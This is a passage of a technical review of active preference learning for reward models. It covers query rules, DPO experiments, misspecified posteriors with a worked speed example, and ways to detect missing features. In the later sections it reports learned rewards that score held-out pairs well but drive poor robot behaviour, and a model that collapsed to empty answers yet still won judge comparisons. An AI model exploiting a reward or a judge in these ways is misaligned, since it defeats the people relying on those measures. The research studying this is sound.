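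It is less clear how much of the gain comes from modelling uncertainty. MaxMin ignores uncertainty and did nearly as well as the new rules, though the judge had to score all 30 responses. DeltaQwen, which needs no labels because it treats the larger model's response as the better one, gave the best DPO model. The ensemble may therefore help mainly by predicting which responses are good and bad without the judge having to score them. Pairing the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards would have tested this, but none of the nine rules does so.

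### Results no better than random

Of the nine rules, InfoMax is the closest to pure exploration. Its reward model beat the one trained on random pairs by 0.019, just short of significance, but its DPO model was clearly worse. So for choosing between responses to a given prompt, a frozen language model with an uncertainty estimate did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed compared with random querying when the rule used the estimate only to find uncertain pairs.

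*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider set of null results, although its experiments did not use a reward head or a posterior. In each round, a language model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs, and DPO updates the model. The active learner keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. Random selection gets the same number of labels.

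For the harmlessness task, Oh and colleagues trained three small models with each of four judges and compared the results with the starting model. Active and random selection each had the higher average win rate in six of the 12 combinations. With GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the four judges, random selection did better in all three comparisons. In one, its model beat the starting model 85% of the time, compared with 66% for active selection. Random selection also remained competitive when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model with three versions of GPT-5 as judges.

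Active selection beat random selection by the most with the two weaker judges, in combinations where some of the random runs had collapsed. With one of these judges, a Gemma model trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, while the model trained on actively selected pairs lost nothing. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection can stabilize fragile training but does not make it more efficient. Win rates are unreliable in such cases. In one run, a model ended up answering every prompt with an empty string, and the judge still preferred it to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

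A round of active selection took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection, because the language model had to write and score extra responses. A linear head with stored features avoids this extra time, since scoring a pair takes a few dot products or a small matrix calculation. Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one active rule and no model above seven billion parameters.

Their rule picks pairs with large gaps, as DeltaUCB does, but it brought no consistent gain. One possible reason is that all the responses to a prompt come from the same model, so they probably differ less in quality than responses from 30 models of very different sizes. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

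Active learning has also failed to beat random selection outside preference learning. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier failures on language-generation tasks with 100 to 500 examples. In the paper's own tests, neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the chosen examples correlated with performance.

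### A tenfold saving from several changes at once

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of standard training on 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels would match a billion. Their system trains a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and uses an ensemble of small heads to estimate uncertainty in the reward and guide the choice of responses to compare.

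The tenfold saving reflects other changes besides the choice of queries. In the standard method, the initial model writes all the responses, and training starts after the last label arrives. The new system updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, so later comparisons involve better responses. It also adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which stops performance from collapsing partway through training. A fairer baseline for the query rule is the researchers' online version without uncertainty estimates, which picks two of 16 responses at random.

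The reward model's lower layers also change during training, so this is not a test of frozen features. It does support the use of linear heads, though, because performance did not improve when Asghari and colleagues replaced the linear head with a nonlinear one in the three versions of their system that did not model uncertainty.

### Why the results differ

Zhao and Jun's learner chose among prompts whose two responses were already fixed, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* kept every prompt and chose the responses. A rule that is useful for one of these tasks could be useless for the other. The best prompts to label may be those that cover unusual features, as in Das and colleagues' example, even if the best pair for a given prompt has an obvious winner.

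Batch size also matters, because all these learners choose many queries before seeing any answers. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50, and *Reviving The Classics* used 125 to 1,000. Das and colleagues rank the whole pool once per batch, so a batch can fill up with nearly identical queries. Accuracy rose when they split the same number of labels into 20 batches instead of five, but each batch also adds training steps, which may explain part of the gain.

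Only Zhao and Jun trained on labels from people. In the other experiments, as in Cercola and colleagues' test of Thompson sampling, a program supplied the labels. When that program is a reward model, its preferences may be easier to fit with another language model's features than a person's would be, because a reward model is also a head on a language model. Asghari and colleagues draw the simulated answers from the same logistic choice model that their learner assumes. Their simulated annotator is much larger than the model they train, which makes its preferences more complex, but those preferences don't shift over time or with fatigue, as a person's can.

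It is still unclear whether a more accurate reward leads to a better language model. Das and colleagues found that it did in both of their tests. The results from the nine datasets in *ActiveUltraFeedback* are less consistent. The correlation between the gains of the reward model and the DPO model is about −0.05 across all nine rules, but 0.78 without DeltaQwen, whose data produced the best DPO model and the worst reward model. DPO does not use the reward model, so this shows only that data can suit one kind of training and not the other. Zhao and Jun used their rewards only to choose the best of eight responses, and did not measure how much a model trained on those rewards would improve.

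## What each rule converges to when the features are insufficient

Nearly every simulated person in the experiments so far had a reward that some w reproduced exactly. For such a person, the query rule affects only how quickly the learner finds that w, because any set of queries that covers every direction of the feature space eventually leads to the same weights. When the features are insufficient, no w reproduces the reward exactly, and the learner converges to the weights that best predict the answers, averaged over the queries it asked. Two rules that ask different queries can therefore converge to different weights for the same person, and further answers only concentrate each rule's posterior more tightly around its own weights.

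### Where the posterior ends up

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that when a model cannot match the true distribution, the Bayesian posterior concentrates, under regularity conditions, around the parameter whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that distribution. This divergence measures how much worse the model predicts the data, on average, than the true probabilities would.

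For preference queries, let q(z) be the share of queries with feature difference z, and let P(z) be the true probability that the person picks the first option. The best-fitting weights minimise

Σ q(z) KL(P(z) ‖ σ(w·z)), where KL(P ‖ p) = P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

Σ q(z) [P(z) − σ(w·z)] z = 0

If the features are sufficient, the true w makes every bracket zero, so q(z) doesn't matter. Otherwise, the prediction errors only have to cancel on average, and changing q(z) changes which errors cancel. Each error is also weighted by z, so an error on a pair with a large feature difference has more influence than an equal error on a pair with a small one.

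The theorem mostly concerns independent observations from a single distribution, which describes random querying. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) also discusses a preliminary extension to independent observations with different distributions, which is closer to a list of queries fixed in advance. Neither case covers a learner that uses earlier answers to choose later queries.

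### One passenger, three limits

Suppose the learner's only feature is speed, and every pair compares a slow drive with a faster one. In 90% of the pairs that occur naturally, the faster drive is one step faster (z = 1), and the passenger prefers it with log-odds of +1, a probability of 0.73. In the other 10%, the faster drive is three steps faster (z = 3), and the log-odds are −1, a probability of 0.27. The passenger likes to go a little faster but not much faster, which no weight w can represent because w·z has the same sign for both kinds of pair.

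With random querying, the condition for the best-fitting weight is

0.9 [0.731 − σ(w)] + 0.3 [0.269 − σ(3w)] = 0

The solution is w = 0.32. To check, σ(0.32) is 0.579 and σ(0.96) is 0.723, so the two terms are 0.137 and −0.136, which cancel apart from rounding.

A learner using information gain eventually asks only about z = 3. Once the posterior is narrow, a query's score is proportional to p(1 − p)z², which is larger for z = 3 whenever w lies between −1.32 and 1.32. If early answers push the estimate outside that range, the learner asks about z = 1 until the estimate returns. The learner then fits the z = 3 pairs exactly, with 3w = −1, so w tends to −0.33. D-optimal design has the same limit.

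Volume removal favours queries with p close to 1/2. A smaller feature difference brings p closer to 1/2, so the rule always selects z = 1, apart from a possible tie on the first question, and the weight tends to 1.

The table compares the three limits on the natural pairs. Log loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's answer, so lower is better.

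| Query rule | Queries asked | Limit of w | Predicted chance at z = 1 (true 0.73) | Predicted chance at z = 3 (true 0.27) | Pairs in the right order | Log loss, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Natural mix | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Volume removal | z = 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 90% | 1.08 |
| Information gain | z = 3 | −0.33 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 10% | 1.10 |

Information gain orders 90% of the natural pairs incorrectly. Volume removal orders as many pairs correctly as random querying, but its predictions for the z = 3 pairs are so confident that its log loss is also worse than 1 bit, the loss from giving every answer a probability of 1/2. In the limit, no rule can have a lower log loss than random querying, because random querying's weights minimise log loss by definition.

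The result reverses if the car has to choose its own speed. The true rewards of the slow drive, the slightly faster one and the much faster one are 0, 1 and −1. Random querying and volume removal both learn a positive w, which makes the car always pick the fastest option, the worst of the three. Information gain learns a negative w, so the car picks the slow drive. Information gain therefore does best here, although it has the worst figures in the table.

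None of these cars picks the middle speed, since a linear reward on one feature is always highest at an extreme. For the same reason, Thompson sampling never shows the middle drive while it learns, because each sampled weight makes either the slowest or the fastest drive the best. It converges to a weight of −0.33 and keeps offering the slow drive, losing one unit of reward per round indefinitely. The regret bound that Li and colleagues proved for their modified version rules this out only because it assumes sufficient features.

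### The formula for a missing feature

This example lacks a feature for the square of the speed. If speed is measured in steps above the slow drive, a reward of (5/3)·speed − (2/3)·speed² gives 1 for one step and −1 for three, so a learner with both features could fit every pair.

Linear regression has a standard formula for the effect of leaving a feature out. Suppose the person gives numerical answers y = w_true·z + γu + noise, where u is the difference in the missing feature and γ is its weight. With one observed feature, a regression on z alone converges to

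w_true + γ E[zu]/E[z²]

where the averages run over the queries asked. With several observed features, the fraction becomes E[zzᵀ]⁻¹E[zu]. The observed feature takes the blame or credit for the missing one to the extent that the two vary together in the queries.

In the speed example, w_true is 5/3, γ is −2/3 and u is z². The fraction is 1 for a learner that asks only about z = 1, 3 for one that asks only about z = 3, and 3.6/1.8 = 2 for the natural mix. The formula gives weights of 1, −1/3 and 1/3, respectively. The first two match the logistic limits exactly, and the third is close to its logistic limit of 0.32.

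If z and u were uncorrelated across queries, linear regression would be unbiased, but a learner cannot balance a feature that it does not record. With yes-or-no answers, the fitted weights would still shrink, because variation in the missing feature makes the person look less consistent. If the missing part of the reward difference is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 and independent of z, the weights come out more than a third too small.

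### When answers influence the next query

With an active rule, the share q(z) and the posterior depend on each other. An outcome is therefore stable only if the weights are the best fit to the queries selected and the rule keeps selecting those queries at those weights. At w = 1, for example, information gain would select z = 3 and the weight would move, so only w = −0.33 is stable for that rule.

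Economists study the same problem in people who act on a wrong model and learn from the results. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium in which each person's actions are optimal given their beliefs, and those beliefs have the smallest KL divergence from the truth under the data that the actions produce. It proves that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reports that the stable outcomes of many such learning processes are equilibria of this kind. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that when a learner has two possible actions, the share of times the learner takes each action converges to an equilibrium with probability 1.

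The last result may be relevant to the speed example, which has two kinds of query. But these theorems are about agents that seek a payoff, and a query rule selects queries for the information they provide, so the theorems do not prove that active preference learning converges.

Behaviour also need not settle on a single action. Esponda and Pouzo mention an earlier study of a monopolist with a wrong model of demand, in which no single price is a steady state. Zhao and Jun's margin rule can similarly keep switching between two queries. Its score is z(c√v − |w|), where v is now the posterior variance of w. While the interval for w includes zero, the score is positive and the learner asks about z = 3, which pulls w towards −0.33. Once the interval excludes zero, both scores are negative and z = 1 has the higher one, so the learner asks about z = 1 and the answers pull w back up. If the learner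 keeps asking instead of stopping when both orders look settled, w stays just below zero and slowly approaches it, with about a quarter of the queries at z = 3. If unlucky early answers put the whole interval above zero, the learner instead asks only about z = 1 and w tends to 1, so the same rule can reach two different limits with the same passenger.

### A posterior that narrows around the wrong weights

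Each answer adds precision whether or not any w fits. After 1,000 answers from the passenger, the three learners would have roughly these posteriors:

- random querying, 0.32 ± 0.05
- volume removal, 1.00 ± 0.07
- information gain, −0.33 ± 0.02

Each learner's posterior would assign almost no probability to the other two results. Information gain produces the narrowest posterior because it chooses queries to narrow it, and it also gets the order wrong on the most natural pairs.

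Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior has the right centre but may have the wrong width. In their example, the model assumes that the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, a 95% interval contains the best-fitting mean only about 49% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) also concludes that actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. Statisticians have a correction for part of this overconfidence.

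The correct width comes from the sandwich covariance, D⁻¹VD⁻¹, where D is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood and V is the actual variance of its slope. When the model is right, D and V are equal and the formula reduces to the usual D⁻¹. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews ways to build a posterior with this width. She also notes that the best-fitting parameter may differ from the one the researcher wants to know, and changing the width cannot fix that.

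For random querying in the speed example, the sandwich standard deviation is about 18% larger than the posterior's, so a nominal 95% interval covers the best-fitting weight about 90% of the time. The sandwich correction changes nothing for the other two rules. A learner that asks only about z = 3 correctly predicts that the passenger will choose the faster drive 27% of the time. The model fits all the data the learner has collected, and only a question about z = 1 could show that it is wrong.

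### Reweighting the answers

If a learner knows how its queries differ from the natural pairs, it can compensate by multiplying each answer's term in the log-likelihood by a weight. The weight is that kind of pair's share of the natural pairs divided by its share of the queries.

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of pair that the learner never asks about, so some queries have to be random. Suppose the learner draws 10% of its queries at random from the natural pairs and asks about z = 3 the rest of the time. Pairs with z = 1 are then 9% of the queries instead of 90%, and each of their answers gets a weight of 10. Pairs with z = 3 are 91% instead of 10%, and each of their answers gets a weight of 0.11. The estimate tends to −0.32 without the weights and to 0.32, the limit for random querying, with them.

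Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, work out the weights for a pool in which each query can be asked only once. Simple inverse probabilities then give a biased estimate, because the pool changes after every query. For a pool of N queries and M answers in total, their preferred weight for the m-th answer is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

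where q_m is the probability with which the learner picked that query. Under random querying q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. The method requires every remaining query to have some chance of selection. A learner can arrange this by mixing in uniform picks, as above, or by turning the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives higher-scoring queries a higher chance. Queries that have no chance of selection leave a bias equal to their contribution to the average loss.

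*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the correction's weights add variance of their own. In the example with 10% random queries, the estimate rests mainly on the few z = 1 answers, and the learner needs about 3.6 times as many answers as with random querying to reach the same precision. But if the learner instead asked about z = 3 in 31% of its queries and reweighted the answers, it would need about a third fewer answers than with random querying. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that reweighting can reduce variance as well as bias when the selection rule suits it.

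They also found that reweighting helped in linear regression but could make neural networks worse. Their explanation is that each data point affects a linear model everywhere but affects a large network mostly near that point, where the bias from active selection can help limit overfitting. A linear head with a few features resembles the linear regression case. A head with 4,096 weights fitted to 100 answers is also linear but has far more parameters than data, so neither result clearly applies.

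Even perfect reweighting recovers only the estimate that random querying would have given. The passenger's weight of 0.32 still puts the z = 3 pairs in the wrong order and makes the car drive at top speed.

### Active learning bias in simulations

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured how much worse a model can perform in this way when its training data are chosen by information gain. They define active learning bias as the proportion by which the actively trained model's expected loss exceeds that of the best-fitting model on the target distribution.

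The main test is a regression in which the true function is a quadratic curve and the fitted models are straight lines, quadratics and cubics. It used 1,000 simulated experiments with 100 queries each. With a quadratic or cubic model, which can represent the true function, information gain reduced the loss faster than random querying, and both reached the same level. With a straight line, information gain ended with a higher loss than random querying, and the gap was larger when the line approximated the curve less well.

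A poorer model had a larger gap because it lost more from the same unrepresentative set of queries than a better model did. In linear regression with known noise, the choice of queries does not depend on the answers, as with the rule that Das and colleagues tested, so these simulations used the same queries however badly the line fitted. The posterior covariance does not depend on the answers either, so a learner could calculate its final confidence before collecting any data.

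Sloman and colleagues then set the model's assumed noise much higher, and the bias disappeared. The result was almost the same when they kept the queries from the low-noise model, so the change in queries was not the reason. They attribute the improvement to wider predictions overlapping more with the truth. But in least squares, the assumed noise does not change the best-fitting line, so the coefficients may be about as wrong as before, with a smaller penalty for each error. The fix also has no direct counterpart for a reward head whose weight vector w can have any length, because a longer w cancels out the extra noise.

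Information gain again led to worse predictions than random querying in simulated choices between 200 gambles and a sure payment of nothing. The learner assumed that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, but the simulated people followed a psychological theory that this model could not represent. Among other remedies, Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory queries, which would also supply the data needed for reweighting.

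### Splitting the error into three parts

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the error that a learner can reduce from the error that it cannot. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best prediction that the model can make on the test distribution and f̂ the learner's actual prediction. The mean squared error on the test distribution is then

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

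The first term comes from the model, and no choice of queries can change it. The second comes from learning the wrong parameters. The third is positive when these two errors tend to point the same way, which Tang and colleagues call amplification, and negative when they tend to offset each other.

If the prediction for the passenger is the log-odds w·z, the best weight on the natural pairs is 1/3 and the first term is 0.8. Information gain and volume removal each add 0.8 in the second term, which doubles the error to 1.6, while random querying adds almost nothing. The third term is zero for every rule because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with anything linear in the same features. If the prediction is instead the choice probability, which is not linear in w, the third term for information gain is −0.013, which offsets a small part of the second term of 0.061.

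Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test error that is proportional to the largest ratio of any query's share of the test queries to its share of the training queries. In the speed example, this ratio is infinite for information gain and 10 for the version with 10% random queries. The actual error can be far below this worst-case bound, but the bound is another reason to give every kind of pair some chance of selection.

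They propose two query rules. The first, R-I, multiplies information gain by a measure of how representative the queries would be after adding the candidate:

score = gain × (1 − λ D_after/D_before)

Here D is a distance between the set of queries and the test distribution, and λ sets how much that distance matters. The second rule, R-IDeA, multiplies this score by a factor that favours queries where the current model disagrees with a second model. The learner trains the second model to fit the same data while differing from the current model.

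The extra factor is meant to find queries where the two kinds of error point the same way, so that an answer would stop them from adding up. The argument for it has a gap, because a large disagreement does not determine the direction of either error. Suppose the truth is 0, the best model predicts 1 and the learner predicts −5. If 1 is also the best model's largest error anywhere, the learner's distance of 6 from that model satisfies the condition in the paper's theorem, but the errors point in opposite directions. In practice, the factor favors queries where two models that both fit the data disagree, which may be useful for a different reason.

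Tang and colleagues tested the rules on three numerical problems, and report the results as curves:

- fitting a line to a quadratic curve with ten queries
- locating two sound sources with 30 queries and wrong values for the signal strengths
- choosing ten times to take blood samples, with a wrong model of how the body absorbs a drug

In the main comparison, R-IDeA had the lowest error on all three problems. On the line-fitting problem, R-I came second, ahead of random querying, and plain information gain did worse than random. When the model was correct, unrepresentative queries did no noticeable harm.

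On the sound and drug problems, R-IDeA chose the least representative queries of any rule and still had the lowest error, so matching the test distribution cannot fully explain its performance. The third term cannot explain the result for the straight line either, because it is zero on the test distribution there, for the same reason as in the speed example. R-IDeA's performance also depends heavily on its settings. With other values of λ and of the disagreement threshold, it did worse than random querying on the sound and drug problems, and on a version of the line-fitting problem where the true function is cubic. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work. A learner could tune them on a set of random queries, but this would use up some of the labels the rule is supposed to save. These results also all come from problems that did not involve preferences.

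### Features with errors in them

A feature can also be present but inaccurate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a learner that cannot observe part of the situation, such as a user's goals or mood. It infers the hidden state with a learned model and computes the features from that inference, so it has only approximate features. The true reward is linear in the exact features, and the answers follow the logistic choice model.

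For N comparisons and d features, their bound on the error in the reward weights has three terms. Leaving out logarithms and constants, they are

√d/(ρ√N) + Tε/√ζ + r√ζ

Here ε is the average error in the inferred state, T is the number of time steps in a trajectory, r is the maximum length of the weight vector, and ρ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic curve. The analysis adds a small amount ζ to the feature covariance to keep it stable. More comparisons reduce only the first term. With the theorem's value of ζ, the other two shrink in proportion to √ε, so only better features can reduce them. After about 1/ε comparisons, the first term is of the same order as the others, and further comparisons improve the bound very little.

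The bound is far too loose to estimate how many labels that would be in practice. With ten time steps and limits of 1 on the length of the features and weights, 1/ρ is about 485 million, and in the full theorem this factor multiplies both the first and second terms. An upper bound also cannot prove that the error stops falling, although the speed example shows that this can happen.

A missing feature is an extreme case of an inaccurate one, since the learner in effect records it as zero in every option. The error is then as large as the feature itself, so a bound of this kind would have a correspondingly high floor. The theorem assumes independent comparisons and does not cover active querying, which could increase the error further. A rule that selects for large s² favours pairs whose recorded features differ a lot, and some of those differences will be due mainly to errors in the features.

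## Experiments with missing features, and ways to detect and repair them

The speed example shows that query rules can converge to different weights for the same person, but it has only one feature and an extreme misfit. Few researchers have measured how well active querying works in milder cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test with pairwise preferences. Its motivating example is a choice between two patients who need the same kidney, described by features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. People may combine such features in ways that no weighted sum can match.

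### Simulated people with non-linear preferences

Keswani and colleagues simulated people who compared options with 3 to 15 features, most of them on a scale from 1 to 10. Each person answered between 5 and 50 questions, without error in the tests of misfit. The learner fitted linear weights to the feature differences with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two kinds of answer with as wide a margin as possible. It chose its questions in one of three ways:

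- by information gain, using the closed form of Houlsby and colleagues
- by a version-space rule, which picks the pair with the smallest |ŵ·z| and is therefore the same as uncertainty sampling
- at random

At every step, both active rules picked from 1,000 newly drawn pairs. The same classifier produced the final weights for every rule, so any difference in accuracy comes from the questions alone. Accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs was averaged over 50 simulated people.

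When the people's rewards were linear in the features, both active rules beat random querying in every configuration. The researchers then tested three ways of violating this linearity assumption and charted the results.

Some simulated people followed a shallow decision tree, with rules such as "give priority to patients over 50", regardless of exact age. With many features, information gain was only marginally more accurate than random querying after 30 questions. With few features, both active rules did about as well as random querying or worse.

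Ties may explain part of this result. The trees have a depth of log d, rounded down. If the logarithm is base 2, a person with four features has a tree with at most four leaves, so at least a quarter of random pairs reach the same leaf and have equal rewards. The simulation records a tie as a choice of the second option, which no linear reward can predict better than chance, so accuracy is at most 87.5%. With 16 features, the minimum share of ties falls to one in 16, which fits the finding that active querying did better with more features.

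Other people cared about interactions (products of features), for instance giving more weight to dependents when the patient is young. Both active rules still beat random querying after 30 questions if there were far fewer interactions than features. Accuracy fell as the number of interactions grew. This misfit may be fairly mild, because if the products use raw values from 1 to 10, a weighted sum of the two features accounts for about 88% of the variance of their product.

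In the remaining test, people used features that were unavailable to the learner. With more features missing, all three rules were less accurate and active querying had a smaller advantage.

Some of that shrinkage occurs because missing features lower the best possible accuracy, which leaves less room above the 50% chance level for one rule to beat another. The best weights on the remaining features predict only about 83% of the answers if a quarter of the features are missing, and about 75% if half are missing.

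The test also seems to leave out the most dangerous case, where a missing feature depends on a visible one. If the simulation draws features independently, as its description suggests, the missing features are uncorrelated with the visible ones, and remain so when queries are chosen by z. The missing features then act much like noise, and all the query rules should lead to roughly the same direction of w. In the speed example, the rules led to different directions because the missing feature was the square of the visible one.

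The researchers' tests with noisy answers support this reading. When they added noise to the reward difference, information gain kept its lead even at high noise levels, but the version-space rule did not. That rule picks pairs with small estimated margins, where noise matters most. When each person's weights varied randomly from one question to the next, both active rules failed to beat random querying at almost every noise level. Active querying also recovered slowly when a person's preferences changed. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active rules were often no better than random querying afterwards, and sometimes worse.

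The study therefore suggests that the advantage of active querying shrinks as the misfit grows, and occasionally reverses. It provides little evidence about reward heads on language models, because it used at most 16 given numerical features rather than thousands of learned ones. It also had no human participants, and Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both actively chosen and random comparisons.

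### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Accuracy on held-out pairs may also be the wrong measure. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards that predicted preferences very well but still produced very poor behaviour. Their reward was a neural network with two hidden layers, so the result does not depend on a linear head.

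They did not choose their queries actively. They trained a policy on the true reward, made it take random actions anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, and used the true reward to label every possible pair of the resulting trajectories. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories and so 52,326 pairs. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward:

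| Simulated robot task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the error was in the reward, not the reinforcement learning.

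In the feeding task, for example, nearly all the recorded trajectories approach the patient's mouth from the front. In these trajectories, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth works as well as the distance, and the network learned to reward a change in the signed difference. The new policy then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the learned reward was even higher. The network could have represented distance, which a linear reward on the signed difference cannot, but almost none of its data required it to.

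In these tasks, the network's inputs included everything the true reward depended on. Tien and colleagues separately tested the feeding task with the information about the food hidden from the reward model. Success fell from 97% to 4%, as the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information in its inputs either, so that information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

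The reward model compensated for the hidden cause by putting more weight on its available inputs, including a joint angle and parts of the robot's action that did not affect the true reward. This is the omitted-feature effect from the previous section, in a network with many inputs.

In a preliminary test, collecting more preferences during training did not solve the problem. The researchers repeatedly took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled all pairs among them and between them and the original trajectories, and continued training. Even with the smallest original dataset, 50 rounds would need more than 22,000 new labels. The behaviour stayed poor even though the test error remained very low. This procedure used no uncertainty estimate, so the test does not show how well choosing queries by information gain would have worked.

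### Testing on held-out pairs

A learner can still detect many misfits by comparing its predictions with the answers to random pairs. The pairs have to be random because an active learner may fit the answers to its own queries perfectly, as the information-gain learner does in the speed example. On 20 random pairs, that learner's probabilities would imply about 12 correct predictions, but it would get about six right.

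However, overall accuracy can miss a misfit. The learner that queried at random has an expected accuracy of 59% and an actual accuracy of about 69%, so accuracy alone suggests no problem. The misfit shows up only when someone groups the pairs by feature difference. For z = 3, the learner predicts that the passenger will choose the faster drive 72% of the time, but the passenger does so 27% of the time. With many features there are many possible groupings, and each needs enough answers to be informative.

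This requires labels for roughly 85 random pairs to get a standard error of five percentage points at an accuracy of about 70%, which is more than the total number of queries in many of the robot studies. The learner can make up for most of these extra labels by recording its prediction for each random pair first and then training on the answer.

Tien and colleagues' results show the limit of the test. Their held-out pairs came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training pairs, and problems appeared when the new policy left that range. It would therefore help to include the trajectory that the learned reward rates highest in the test. If a person prefers an ordinary recorded trajectory to that one, the comparison reveals an error in the reward that the other 1,770 comparisons did not.

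### Asking the same question again

Wrong predictions can also come from a person answering inconsistently, and repeating questions helps to distinguish this from missing features. Keswani and colleagues describe an earlier kidney-allocation study in which participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, with six comparisons repeated in every session. On some of the repeated questions, 10–18% of answers differed from the participant's own majority choice. A model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 82–90% of the time on those questions. If a learned reward does much worse on them, inconsistency cannot fully explain its errors.

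In the speed example, suppose the learner that queried at random asks the same question, with z = 3, ten times. It predicts about seven choices of the faster drive but gets about three. If its prediction were right, three or fewer such choices would occur less than 1% of the time.

A sharper test is to offer two different options with identical features. The answers give no information about w, but a person who keeps choosing the same option must be responding to something outside the features. If the features were sufficient, the person would choose the same option at least nine times out of ten only about 2% of the time. The test cannot detect when a known feature is modeled with the wrong curve, as when a passenger prefers moderate speed but the reward is linear in speed, because both options have the same speed.

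Repeated answers are hard to interpret if people remember what they said or always favour the option on the left. Spreading the repeats out and swapping the order of the options helps, but over a long gap people may change their minds, which looks like noise. In the kidney study, many participants' weights changed considerably from one session to the next.

### Poor fit under every weight vector

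In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues look for missing features by estimating how consistent the person appears to be. They fix the length of w at 1 and keep a joint posterior over w and the rationality coefficient β. If some w explains the person's behaviour, its most probable β is high. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every w, the robot concludes that its features are inadequate. It can then stop to ask for clarification or ignore the input.

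They tested this on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were motion efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the features, β was low for every w.

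The test failed when a known feature could stand in for the missing one. When the person was in a different place, some of the paths that avoided them also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The test can also raise a false alarm. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the feature rewarded lowering it to table height at once, so single demonstrations looked inconsistent even though the robot had the right feature. From all 12 demonstrations, the robot found the correct weights.

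Bobu and colleagues also adapted the method to physical corrections, where a person pushes the robot's arm as it moves. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A much larger push than this suggests that the person was trying to change something else. In a study with 12 more people, a robot that discounted such pushes had significantly lower regret when the person was correcting an unknown feature, and did no worse when the feature was known. Discounting these pushes reduces the harm from misinterpreting them, but the robot still does not learn what the person wanted.

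Nobody in this study answered comparisons, and the test would probably be weaker with them, because a comparison is a choice between two paths while a demonstration is a choice among a huge number. In the linear logistic model, β is the length of w. Random querying in the speed example gives w = 0.32, although the passenger's real preferences have log-odds of 1 in one direction or the other, so the passenger looks less decisive than they are. A careless person would also produce a short w, so repeated questions are needed to distinguish carelessness from a missing feature. With volume removal or information gain, the learner fits its own queries exactly, so β does not indicate a problem.

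The test is even less informative for a large head. With 4,096 weights and 100 linearly independent feature differences, there is a w to fit whatever answers the person gives. Bobu and colleagues make the same point about flexible reward models in general. Each input may have an explanation, and the robot needs much more input before it finds that no single explanation fits all of it.

### Mixing in random queries

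The simplest repair is to ask some of the questions at random, but the evidence for it is indirect. Keswani and colleagues compared purely random with purely active querying and did not test a mixture. Tang and colleagues found, in a regression problem, that a selection rule that gave too little weight to representative queries did worse than random selection.

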